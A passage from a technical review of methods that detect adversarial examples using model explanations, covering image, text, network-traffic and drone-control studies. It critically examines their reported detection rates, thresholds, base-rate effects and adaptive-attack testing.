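| PGD, mixed budgets | 77% | 48% |
| FGSM | 99% | 14% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that a detector trained on Carlini–Wagner can detect unknown attacks, including $L_\infty$ ones. But the detector caught only 14% of FGSM images, which is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. The first three attacks in the table, like Carlini–Wagner, tend to stop near a class boundary, while FGSM and PGD often go further. This difference probably explains the detection rates better than the choice of norm does, since the detector transfers well to JSMA, which minimises $L_0$.

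### Combining several explanations

Wang, Wu and colleagues found an even larger gap between these two groups of attacks in *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety* (2020). Their X-Ensemble system has five convolutional networks. Four take explanation maps of the image as input, made with plain gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network one layer at a time. The fifth takes the image itself. Each network classifies its input as clean, attacked under $L_2$ or attacked under $L_\infty$. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees that vote, then makes the final decision.

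These are the AUCs on CIFAR-10 for attacks absent from the training data. DDN is another attack that looks for a small $L_2$ change, and One Pixel changes three pixels in this test.

| Attack in the test | Trained on FGSM | Trained on DeepFool | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.00 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| DDN | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| One Pixel | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

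A detector trained on one kind of attack can do no better than guessing on another, but adding a single well-chosen attack to the training data recovers most of the lost performance. The training data should include at least one attack that uses a fixed perturbation budget and one that stops at the decision boundary.

The fifth network used only the raw image, without explanations. With all the attacks in its training data, it reached an AUC of at least 0.98 against FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-10, but only 0.83 against DeepFool and 0.86 against untargeted Carlini–Wagner, which accepts any wrong class. The full ensemble reached 0.98 against both, so the explanations help mainly with the smallest perturbations.

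Guided backpropagation alone reached 0.99 on the same two attacks. Its maps hardly change when random numbers replace the network's weights, so a map can apparently be useful for detection without being a faithful explanation.

Detection was worse when the attacker used a stand-in for the classifier. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's AUC for attacks that minimise $L_2$ fell to between 0.79 and 0.82. Wang and colleagues point out that such attacks succeed less often, which reduces the risk somewhat, but these AUCs already exclude failed attacks.

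X-Ensemble also repairs flagged images instead of discarding them. It adds noise to a random half of the highest-scoring pixels and passes the result to a fine-tuned copy of the classifier. On CIFAR-10, the whole system classified 74% of untargeted Carlini–Wagner images correctly but only 41% of untargeted PGD images. A controller that relied on repaired images would still act on many wrong labels.

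*ExAD* (Vardhan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses a separate detector for each combination of class and explanation method, so ten classes and four methods require 40 detectors. The system flags an input if any detector for its predicted class classifies the explanation as abnormal. An operator can train the detectors on both clean and adversarial explanations or on clean ones alone. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), ExAD caught more than 98% of images from each of six attacks, with a false positive rate below 1.1%. Requiring an input to pass every detector for its class makes evasion harder, but each additional detector adds some false positives.

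### Learning from clean explanations alone

A detector trained without examples of attacks usually uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input into fewer numbers and then rebuild it. The network learns to rebuild inputs like those in its training data, so a large error suggests that an input is unusual.

Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, applied this to plain-gradient maps of MNIST digits. They sorted the maps of the 60,000 training images by predicted class and trained one autoencoder per class, which compresses the 784 scores to 64 numbers and back. At test time, the classifier's output determines which autoencoder to use, and the detector flags the image if the error exceeds the threshold for that class. The AUC, averaged over the ten classes, depended on the attack and its budget (MIM is a version of BIM that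 builds up momentum in a consistent direction):

| Attack | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.930 | 0.958 | 0.981 |
| PGD | 0.972 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| MIM | 0.980 | 0.994 | 0.997 |

Ko and Lim also compare their detector's accuracy with that of four earlier detectors, and theirs ranks first or second at the budgets they compare. These accuracies are harder to interpret than the AUCs, which don't depend on the ratio of adversarial to clean images. For PGD at a budget of 0.3, the test set had 69,823 adversarial images and 10,000 clean ones, so a detector that flagged every image would score 87%.

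The method relies on the classifier's gradients forming different patterns for different inputs. The four-pixel classifier does not meet this condition, because its gradient for "obstacle" is a multiple of (10, −10, 10, −10) for every image. An autoencoder could rebuild every such map from one number, the multiplier, and would rebuild the maps of forged images just as well. Deep networks are far from linear, but an attack on one is still not guaranteed to produce an unfamiliar pattern.

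Explanations vary much more across clean photographs than across digits, so these results may not hold for camera images. The approach is more promising for network records, because each feature has a fixed meaning.

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, from November 2025, applies the idea to them. The data come from a testbed of 105 internet-connected devices that recorded normal traffic and 33 kinds of network attack. A neural network classifies each record as benign or malicious from 39 features, such as packet sizes and protocol flags. The record's fingerprint $z$ is the list of 39 SHAP values behind that decision. An autoencoder trained on clean fingerprints produces a reconstruction $\hat{z}$, and the detector flags the record if

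$$\|z - \hat{z}\|_2^2 > \tau.$$

The researchers set $\tau$ to 0.02, the 99th percentile of the errors on clean validation records. They then tested on 10,000 clean records and 10,000 adversarial records per attack:

| Detector | Clean records flagged | FGSM missed | PGD missed | DeepFool missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP autoencoder | 45 | 52 | 0 | 96 |
| Comparison model | 265 | 1,023 | 790 | 3,351 |

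That is a false positive rate of 0.45% and a true positive rate of at least 99%. The attacks changed the explanations a great deal. The time between packets ranked 33rd in importance on clean records, but 2nd under FGSM and 4th under PGD. (The SHAP values printed for FGSM and DeepFool are identical for all 39 features, although the detection results differ, so one set is probably a copying mistake.)

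The proposed model beats the comparison model by a wide margin, but this result is hard to interpret because the study describes the comparison model in two incompatible ways. In one passage it is adversarially trained on FGSM examples, while in another both models are autoencoders trained only on clean data.

The study defines the training set as fingerprints of records whose true label is malicious. This makes some sense, since an intruder would want to disguise malicious traffic as benign. In use, though, the operator doesn't know the true label, and most traffic is benign. If the 10,000 clean test records were also all malicious, the 0.45% doesn't show how often ordinary traffic would set off the alarm.

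The attacks may be unrealistic as well. In the study, FGSM and PGD can slightly change any feature, including the flag for whether a connection uses TCP, a standard internet protocol. Some altered records may therefore describe traffic that nobody could send, which would make them easier to detect than a real evasion.

### Masking words in text

An attacker can't change a word by 0.01, so attacks on text classifiers swap or misspell whole words. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, detect such changes by removing important words and measuring how far the text's embedding moves. An embedding is the list of numbers with which a language model represents a text. GPS works as follows:

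1. Compute the embedding $e(T)$ of the text $T$ by averaging the model's final-layer outputs over all the pieces of words.
2. Rank the words by the size of the loss gradient at each word. This is the explanation step.
3. Replace each of the top 20 words in turn with a mask symbol and compute the new embedding $\tilde{e}_k$.
4. Record the sensitivity $s_k = 1 - \cos(e(T), \tilde{e}_k)$, which is 0 if the embedding keeps its direction.
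5. Feed the sensitivities and importance scores, in the original word order, to a small recurrent network that reads the sequence in both directions and classifies the text.

The average sensitivity was 0.028 for adversarial texts and 0.014 for clean ones. Masking random words gave nearly the same ratio, so the instability seems to affect the whole text, not just the words the attacker changed. Gradient ranking still detected adversarial texts better than random choice in all 18 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier. Part of that advantage may come from the importance scores, since the random version sets them all to 1.

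Tuck and Verma report a detection accuracy of over 85%. The average is about 88%, but accuracy was below 85% in five of the 18 combinations of attack, dataset and classifier. All five involved BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to choose replacement words that fit the context. The lowest accuracy was 75.5%, on film reviews with the DeBERTa classifier.

The recurrent network in GPS trains on labelled examples of attacks, although Tuck and Verma describe GPS as attack-agnostic. How well it detects other attacks depends on which attacks it was trained on. It had an F1 score of 0.915 when trained on TextFooler, which substitutes similar words, and tested on DeepWordBug, which misspells words, but only 0.649 when trained on DeepWordBug and tested on BERT-Attack. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. Tuck and Verma attribute the lower score to training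 on DeepWordBug, the weakest of their attacks, because a detector learns less from it about stronger ones.

GPS runs the language model once for each masked word. Masking five words instead of 50 kept over 98% of the performance, so an operator short of computing power can run the model far fewer times.

### New attacks, new classifiers and attacks on the detector

Ko and Lim criticise Fidel and colleagues' SHAP signatures for relying on known attacks, which they say weakens detection of unknown ones. Fidel and colleagues' results don't show this weakness, probably because they trained on a broad mix of attacks. The clear failures come from detectors trained on a single attack. A detector that learns only from explanations of clean inputs doesn't require choosing training attacks, but both studies of such detectors used fairly simple data and three gradient-based attacks each, so they give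 little evidence of how well the approach would work on photographs or against attacks that vary their confidence.

When the classifier changes, its explanations change too, so either kind of detector may need retraining. Retraining an autoencoder means computing new explanations for clean data, training on them and resetting the threshold. A detector trained on attacks also needs new adversarial inputs made against the new classifier, which takes more work. The traffic study describes its method as needing no retraining, but that can only refer to the classifier.

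Only Tuck and Verma directly test a change of classifier here. A GPS detector trained on RoBERTa, another language model, had an F1 score of 0.886 on RoBERTa and 0.827 on DeBERTa. When trained on DeBERTa, it scored 0.852 on DeBERTa and 0.880 on RoBERTa. Reusing an old detector for a while after the classifier changes may therefore be tolerable, at least for text.

Most of the studies did not try an adaptive attack:

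| Study | What the detector learns from | Adaptive attack tried |
|---|---|---|
| Fidel and colleagues | Clean and adversarial inputs | No, left to future work |
| Yang and colleagues (ML-LOO) | Clean and adversarial inputs | No |
| Wang and colleagues (X-Ensemble) | Clean and adversarial inputs | Yes |
| Vardhan and colleagues (ExAD) | Either | Yes |
| Ko and Lim | Clean inputs | No |
| *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection* | Clean inputs | No |
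| Tuck and Verma (GPS) | Clean and adversarial inputs | Not in the conference paper |

An attacker who can compute gradients through both models can search for one perturbation that fools them together. Yang and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier detector that fed explanation maps to a neural network. It also applies to ML-LOO, because logistic regression has gradients too. Fidel and colleagues say that an adaptive attack on their detector would not be trivial because the computation of SHAP values isn't differentiable. That is a weak defence for the last layer of a network, because the formula given earlier for the class scores is easy to differentiate.

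Wang and colleagues chose a random forest partly because it has no gradients for an attacker to follow. They attacked the networks that feed it, one at a time, and between 26% and 45% of the resulting images got past the whole detector. Only about a tenth of those also fooled the classifier, but the attacks targeted the detector alone, so this low figure is weak evidence of how an attacker who targets both would fare. Wang and colleagues also ran a joint attack on the classifier and four of the five networks, and X-Ensemble still classified 67% to 71% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly.

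Vardhan and colleagues ran attacks that each targeted the classifier and one explanation method. On average, ExAD still detected over 88% of these attacks, compared with more than 98% of ordinary attacks. Images that fooled one gradient-based method tended to fool the other too, and the same was true among methods that pass scores back through the layers. An ensemble therefore gains more from mixing the two kinds than from adding another method of the same kind.

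## Setting the alarm threshold and testing on ordinary attacks

A detector gives each input a suspicion score, and the operator must choose the threshold at which the system discards the input. Researchers mostly compare detectors by AUC, which summarizes performance across all thresholds. When attacks are rare, however, the operator needs a threshold strict enough to produce few false alarms. Several detectors with good AUCs catch few attacks at such a threshold, even when the attacker knows nothing about the detector.

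### Setting a threshold from clean inputs

To aim for a false positive rate of 1%, the operator runs clean inputs through the detector and sets the threshold so that the detector flags 1% of them. Setting the threshold accurately takes a lot of clean data. With 1,000 clean inputs, the detector flags only ten, and the false positive rate on new inputs from the same source will usually be between 0.4% and 1.6%. With 5,000, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%.

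Testing a stricter threshold takes far more clean inputs. A detector that flags none of $n$ clean inputs could still have a true false positive rate of up to about $3/n$, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean inputs with none flagged, three times as many as the CIFAR-10 test set contains.

New inputs may also differ from those used to set the threshold. Bhusal and colleagues think a detector is highly unlikely to keep exactly the same false positive rate on test data, so they compared the intended and actual rates. PASA, their noise-probe detector, stayed closer to the intended rate than the other detectors on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though another noise-based detector had lower rates on CIFAR-100. Part of the shift may come from taking the 5,000 clean images from the classifier's own training set, since a network's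 predictions are usually more confident on images it was trained on.

The tests also left out some of the clean images most likely to cause false alarms. Each test used 1,000 clean images that the classifier had labelled correctly, but the CIFAR-100 classifier gets only 64% of test images right, so more than a third were excluded. Many misclassified images probably lie near a class boundary, where a clean image can look adversarial. Discarding them might help the controller, because their labels are wrong, but the user would still get a false alarm.

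*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested programs that look for signs that an attacker has taken over an AI agent. Three of them raised false alarms more often on harmless cases that resembled attacks than on other harmless cases. For a road camera, the equivalent cases would be glare, heavy rain and half-hidden signs. An operator who sets the threshold on clear daytime images will probably get many more false alarms than planned.

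### What the AUC leaves out

The AUC is the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate $u$:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \int_0^1 \mathrm{TPR}(u)\,du.$$

The part of the ROC curve where the false positive rate $u$ is below 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to the AUC, so a detector could catch no adversarial inputs at a false positive rate of 1% and still have an AUC of almost 0.99.

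Bhusal and colleagues report both measures for PASA. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results:

| Network and attack | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, FGSM 8/255 | 0.87 | 22.6% | 22.9% | 56.8% |
| ResNet, FGSM 16/255 | 0.97 | 64.9% | 97.1% | 100% |
| ResNet, PGD 8/255 | 0.83 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 52.0% |
| ResNet, Carlini–Wagner 0.15 | 0.98 | 82.2% | 97.8% | 99.7% |
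| VGG, FGSM 32/255 | 0.88 | 16.2% | 30.2% | 51.8% |
| VGG, PGD 8/255 | 0.74 | 53.7% | 55.0% | 55.3% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, PASA misses more than three-quarters of weak FGSM attacks, even though its AUC against them is 0.87. Raising the false positive rate to 5% barely improves detection. On VGG, the AUC is higher for FGSM than for PGD, but at a 1% false positive rate PASA catches less than a third as many FGSM images as PGD images.

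A detector with a poor AUC can also be useful. Against BIM with a budget of 16/255 on the ImageNet ResNet, PASA has an AUC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, but catches 36.9% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. The AUC is low because most of the other attacked images look less suspicious than a typical clean image.

The AUC can also rank two detectors in the wrong order. When Yang and colleagues tested detectors trained on Carlini–Wagner images against FGSM, ML-LOO had an AUC of 0.796 and caught 4% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Another detector, LID, which estimates how many independent directions the network's internal features vary in, had an AUC of only 0.610 but caught 7% at the same false positive rate. Neither caught enough attacks to be much use, but an operator choosing by AUC would have picked the worse one. It is better to decide first how many clean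 inputs the system can tolerate losing, and then compare true positive rates at that level.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

The 82.2% detection rate in the table is one of PASA's better results on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 1%. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is an attack. A million inputs then contain 100 attacks and 999,900 clean inputs. The detector flags about 82 of the attacks and about 10,000 of the clean inputs, which is roughly 122 false alarms for every attack it catches.

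The share of flags that are correct is called precision. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, gives the general formula, where $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are attacks:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

For PASA against the Carlini–Wagner attack on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, it gives:

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Precision at 1% false positives | Precision at 5% false positives |
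|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.6% | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 0.2% |

If one input in 10,000 is an attack, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 12,000 for half the flags to be correct. That assumes the detector still catches 82.2% of attacks, and at such a strict threshold it would almost certainly catch fewer.

Stefan Axelsson described this problem for network intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that the field still has no clear idea of how low a false positive rate needs to be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a practical case, a model that looks for intruders who misuse a computer's legitimate commands. When the researchers checked its output, they found far more false positives than they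 had expected, and later attributed this to the rarity of real attacks.

The AUC doesn't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (2022) varied the test data from one clean input per adversarial input to ten, and the AUC stayed about the same. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, a detector with an AUC of 0.879 produced 12.2 false alerts for each true one, even though 2% of the cases were attacks.

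Nobody knows in advance what share of inputs will be attacks, partly because attackers decide it. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible shares. It also suggests running the detector only when a decision matters, which raises the share of attacks among the inputs it checks. For example, a car might run its detector only when the classifier's output would change the car's speed or direction.

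Precision matters most to the person who receives the alerts, who will soon stop reading them if 99% are false. The false positive rate matters more for the controller, because it loses 1% of its clean inputs whether or not anyone is attacking. How much harm this does depends on how the controller acts when an input is missing.

### False alarms in a stream of frames

A detector that checks 10 camera frames a second checks 36,000 an hour. A false positive rate of 1% then means 360 false flags an hour, or one every 10 seconds on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in $n$ frames is $1 - 0.99^n$, which is 63% over 10 seconds and 99.8% over a minute.

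One remedy is to raise the alarm only after several flagged frames in a row. If the detector flags each frame independently with probability $p$, the average wait for $k$ flags in a row is

$$\frac{1-p^k}{(1-p)\,p^k}\ \text{frames}.$$

With $p = 0.01$ this gives the wait for a false alarm. With PASA's true positive rates at the same threshold, it gives the time needed to detect an attack that stays in view:

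| Flags required in a row | Average wait for a false alarm | Delay, Carlini–Wagner (82.2% caught) | Delay, weak FGSM (22.6% caught) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 0.12 seconds | 0.44 seconds |
| 2 | 17 minutes | 0.27 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| 3 | 28 hours | 0.45 seconds | 11 seconds |

Requiring three flags before raising an alarm makes false alarms about 10,000 times rarer, and an attack that the detector usually catches takes only a third of a second longer to detect. A weak attack continues for 11 seconds before the alarm, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 150 metres in that time.

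The errors aren't independent, though. Two frames a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so whatever made the first one look suspicious is usually still there in the second. Suppose that after a false flag, the next frame has an 80% chance of being falsely flagged too, while the overall rate stays at 1%. False flags then come in runs that last five frames on average, with a new run starting about every 50 seconds. Since 64% of the runs reach three frames, the system raises a false alarm about every 78 seconds instead of every 28 hours.

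Linked errors also affect the detection of attacks. If a printed pattern gets past the detector in one frame, it will probably get past in the next few. In the extreme case, where all frames of an attack get the same result, a detector with a true positive rate of 22.6% misses 77.4% of attacks, however long they stay in view.

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet consist of separate photographs, so results on them can't show how strongly the detector's errors on neighbouring frames are linked. An operator can assess this by running the detector on many hours of ordinary recordings and counting alarms per hour. Leaving more time between the frames that count towards an alarm makes their errors less strongly linked, but it also delays detection. Basing an alarm on several inputs is less suited to network traffic, where a single altered record may be the whole attack.

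### Where PASA misses ordinary attacks

PASA's results vary a great deal between datasets and attacks, even though none of these attacks takes account of the detector. Bhusal and colleagues compared it with four other detectors that set their thresholds on clean inputs:

| Data and network | PASA, average AUC | Best rival, average AUC | PASA's lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.55 (BIM 64/255) |
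| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 (FGSM 8/255) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.75 (BIM 8/255) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.60 (PGD and BIM 8/255) |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.51 (BIM 8/255) |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.37 (BIM 8/255) |

Most of the low scores come from the smallest budget tested, 8/255. PASA usually detects larger changes more easily, but an attacker has no reason to make a larger change than necessary. The largest budget in Yang and colleagues' mixed PGD test was also 8/255.

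MNIST is the exception. At a false positive rate of 1%, PASA catches every PGD image at every budget, but only 3% to 4% of BIM images and 2.1% of Carlini–Wagner images. At a nominal rate of 5%, it catches 3.4% of the Carlini–Wagner images, so an attacked digit would be less likely to raise the alarm than a clean one. The small size of the digits, which Bhusal and colleagues give as the reason, can't fully explain these results, because the PGD images are just as small. PGD and BIM used the same step size in these tests. PGD differed only in starting from a random point and taking 40 steps instead of 10, so one of those differences must matter a lot.

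PASA also did badly against a version of PGD that limits the $L_2$ distance. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet its AUC was 0.59, and its four rivals scored between 0.38 and 0.55. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients may not reflect such subtle changes. The size of the change may matter more than the choice of norm. The $L_2$ attack moved images by a straight-line distance of 0.25 on average, while even the weakest $L_\infty$ attack moved them by 1.46.

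This also limits what the good Carlini–Wagner results show. Bhusal and colleagues used an $L_\infty$ version of that attack with a budget of 0.15, or about 38/255. The better-known version looks for the smallest $L_2$ change, and the 82.2% figure doesn't measure how PASA would perform against it.

U-LOO, which applies the interquartile range to integrated gradients instead of leave-one-out, was the competing method that performed closest to chance on CIFAR-10. With VGG and a false positive rate of 1%, it caught only 1% to 4% of attacked images for most attacks. On MNIST, however, it caught every PGD image. On ImageNet, its AUC against BIM was between 0.15 and 0.19, which means that attacked images usually had narrower spreads than clean ones. A threshold that flags only wide spreads would miss nearly all of these attacked images.

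PASA did much better on network traffic, with AUCs from 0.97 to 0.99 against five attacks on an intrusion classifier. Bhusal and colleagues warn that these attacks, too, may have produced impossible records.

### Traffic signs and NoiseCAM

Traffic signs are closer to the intended use of these detectors, and the results on them are worse. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Explainable AI for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2026) tested the NoiseCAM detector on a German collection of about 52,000 small images of 43 kinds of sign. NoiseCAM makes two activation maps, one that weights each of the network's internal grids as a whole and one that weights each position within the grids separately. The difference between the maps is supposed to show activity caused by the attack rather than by the sign.

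According to the study's summary, NoiseCAM identified about 53% of adversarial inputs. In the detailed results, 53% is roughly the accuracy, the share of all images it correctly classified as attacked or not. It caught a smaller share of the attacks, 45.2% for FGSM with a budget of 0.01 and 32.3% with 0.10.

The threshold is the median score of images with random noise added, so about half of those images score above it. If attacked images scored no differently from noisy ones, the detector would flag half of each and be right 50% of the time, so an accuracy of 53% is barely better than chance.

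The reported precision confirms this. If the test had equal numbers of attacked and other images, which fits the published figures, NoiseCAM flagged about 42% of the other images at the smallest budget and 26% at the largest. Randomly flagging images at those rates would have caught 42% and 26% of the attacks, while NoiseCAM caught 45% and 32%.

A stricter threshold would cut the false alarms but wouldn't make the detector reliable, because its AUC was only 0.52 to 0.53, close to chance, and 0.39 in a separate test. The attacks had success rates above 90% at the larger budgets. The explanation maps of attacked signs mostly still highlighted the sign, but more faintly and diffusely.

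The study attributes the weak result partly to the images, which are only 32 pixels wide. CIFAR-10 images are the same size, and PASA averaged an AUC of 0.93 on them with a ResNet, so low resolution can't be the whole reason. The classifier was also much shallower than a ResNet, and NoiseCAM measures something different from PASA.

Checking the classifier's confidence did much better than NoiseCAM, with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.83. It caught more than 90% of the attacks, but with the same kind of threshold it must also have flagged over half of the other images. This check requires no extra computation, so anyone proposing a detector based on explanations should show that it beats this baseline.

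Detection also varied between signs. At the largest budget, the AUC reached 0.73 to 0.76 for three signs, including "no passing", and was around 0.35 or lower for three others, including "road work". Some of this spread may be chance, since the rarer signs have few test images, but the ranking of signs changed little across budgets. An average over all signs could therefore hide a complete failure on one of them, and several hazard warnings were among the signs with the worst detection.

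### Explanations that change when the attack fails

The attacks so far fooled the classifier, but an explanation can also change when an attack fails. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, studied this in decision-tree classifiers for phishing links and network traffic. One of these was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before.

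They measured robustness by averaging the classifier's accuracy over perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.30, a measure they had introduced in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026). One of their attacks, ZOO, estimates the gradient by nudging each feature and recording how the output changes. XGBoost's output is constant over small regions, so most nudges change nothing and ZOO moves in a more or less random direction. On the phishing data, average accuracy under ZOO was 0.980, compared with 0.981 on clean inputs. Square Attack, which searches at random and doesn't need gradients, cut average accuracy to 0.362.

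Although ZOO hardly ever changed XGBoost's answer, it did change the SHAP values. Rajhans and Khawarev summarise the change in a stability index,

$$\mathrm{ESI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} \frac{\bar D(\epsilon)}{\bar D(\epsilon_{\max})}\,d\epsilon,$$

where $\bar D(\epsilon)$ is the average absolute change in the SHAP values at budget $\epsilon$. XGBoost scored 0.111 on the phishing data, which means that the average change across all budgets was already 89% of the change at the largest one.

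The index measures how early the change appears, not how large it is. A tiny change that appeared at once and then stayed constant would also score close to 0. Under Square Attack on one set of network traffic, XGBoost scored as more stable than a random forest, although its SHAP values moved about ten times as far. That comparison is rough, because the two models' SHAP values are in different units. The results show that explanations can change while the label stays the same, but the index can't show whether the change is big enough to set off an alarm.

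*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) similarly found that the features a financial model seemed to rely on could shift substantially while its AUC stayed within a few percentage points of the clean result. The study suggests that changes in explanations might serve as an early warning.

These studies measure the change by comparing each attacked input with its clean original. In *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI*, Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026) train a detector on these differences, using SHAP values from matched clean and attacked traffic. They found the differences informative, but not enough to separate the two groups perfectly. Live traffic has no clean copy, so an operator using this detector would need a substitute, such as a typical explanation for the predicted class.

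In a detect-then-discard system, flagging a failed attack alerts the user that someone may be probing the system, but it also makes the controller discard an input that the classifier got right. The ZOO attack on XGBoost amounted to little more than random noise, yet it still changed the explanations. Noise from a worn sensor or a poor connection might also change them, so the clean data used to set the threshold should include inputs with realistic noise.

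## A worked case of a drone steered by a learned controller

Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built detectors for a simulated drone that a neural network steers directly. The detectors use explanations of the controller's own policy, the function that turns each observation into a command, whereas most detectors of this kind explain a classifier whose output goes to a controller. The study also reports the computing time for each stage, which shows whether an explanation can be computed in time to be useful.

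### From laser scan to steering command

The drone flies around obstacles towards a goal 20 metres ahead. A laser scanner measures the distance to surrounding objects, and software converts the scan into a depth image whose values run from 0 at zero metres to 1 at 100 metres. The policy receives five consecutive depth images, along with the distance and bearing of the goal. It outputs two numbers between −1.5 and 1.5. One is the forward speed, and the other is multiplied by 30 to give the turning rate in degrees per second.

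The policy learned by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a score. The drone earned 5 points for reaching the goal, lost 2 for a crash, and collected smaller rewards for progress. The training method uses two networks. The critic $Q(s,a)$ learns to predict the total future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The actor $\mu(s)$, which is the policy, learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. After each step, training moves the critic's prediction towards

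$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\, Q'\big(s_{t+1}, \mu'(s_{t+1})\big),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward, $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and the primes mark slowly updated copies of the two networks. Only the actor is needed to fly the drone.

Hickling and colleagues also gave the drone an artificial potential field, a set of formulas that steers it away from nearby obstacles and towards the goal. The drone completed the test course 97% of the time with this aid and 80% without it. The formulas require the obstacles' positions, so a real drone in an unfamiliar place would need a vision system to locate each one.

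### The attack on the depth image

A steering command has no wrong class, so Hickling and colleagues had to decide how large a change counts as a successful attack. They chose a change of at least 1 in the turning output, or 30 degrees a second:

$$\big|\mu_{\text{turn}}(x^*) - \mu_{\text{turn}}(x)\big| \ge 1.$$

The attacker has a copy of the policy and alters only the depth image, using the Basic Iterative Method (BIM) with a perturbation budget of 1/255 and 20 iterations. Even at the best settings, only about 61% of attacks met the threshold, though another passage gives 68%. The goal's bearing, which the attacker can't change, sometimes outweighed the altered image.

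On a scale of 100 metres, a budget of 1/255 allows a shift of 39 centimetres in a pixel's value. The study's formula for BIM lacks the usual step that keeps the total change within the budget. If the code follows the formula, 20 iterations could change a pixel's value by up to 7.8 metres.

The attack's effect depended on the drone's distance from an obstacle. At 3 metres, the attack changed the turning rate by 21 to 26 degrees a second, and at 2 metres by about 53. At 1.5 metres the change exceeded 60 for most bearings, but at 1 metre there was none. Hickling and colleagues suggest that the attack had no effect at 1 metre because the obstacle filled the whole image, leaving no edges to exploit.

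The drone recovers from a single bad command, so the attack covered five steps in a row, starting at a random moment. The completion rate fell to 35%.

The study's summary describes this as a fall from 97% to 35%, but the attacked flights also had the obstacle-avoidance aid switched off. The fair comparison is with the 80% the drone managed without the aid, which is a fall of 45 percentage points instead of 62. The study's conclusion gives a reduction of 56%, which matches the relative fall from 80% to 35%. Hickling and colleagues switched the aid off to represent a drone that can't identify obstacles under attack. That is reasonable if the aid relies on the same depth image, but an aid with its own sensor would keep working. They don't report how many flights the 35% is based on.

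### Three detectors

All three detectors use SHAP values for the turning rate. The forward speed stays near its maximum throughout a flight, so its SHAP values hardly vary.

Hickling and colleagues first tried a fully connected network, the type Fidel and colleagues had used on SHAP signatures of images. It reached an accuracy of 56%, where guessing would give 50%.

The convolutional detector treats the SHAP values as pictures, with positive and negative values in different colours. When the input is normal, the largest values should lie along the edges of obstacles, while an attack should shift some of the importance to the pixels it altered. This detector reached 80%.

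The recurrent detector is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence one item at a time and retains information from earlier items. It takes 48 SHAP values from inside the policy for each of ten consecutive steps and checks for a sudden change. Its accuracy was 91% on validation data and 90% in the final test.

The recurrent detector's advantage may come partly from its training data, not only its design. It trained on 15,000 clean and 15,000 attacked samples, while the convolutional detector's training set started from 4,000 states. Neither Hickling and colleagues nor Fidel and colleagues tested a detector that reads the neurons' activity directly, without computing an explanation.

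The test of the convolutional detector used 1,000 clean states and 1,000 attacked ones. With equal numbers, accuracy is the average of two rates:

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{TPR} + (1 - \mathrm{FPR})\big].$$

An accuracy of 90% could therefore mean that a detector catches every attack but flags 20% of clean states, or that it catches 80% of attacks and raises no false alarms. Hickling and colleagues counted missed attacks and false alarms separately but published only the accuracy.

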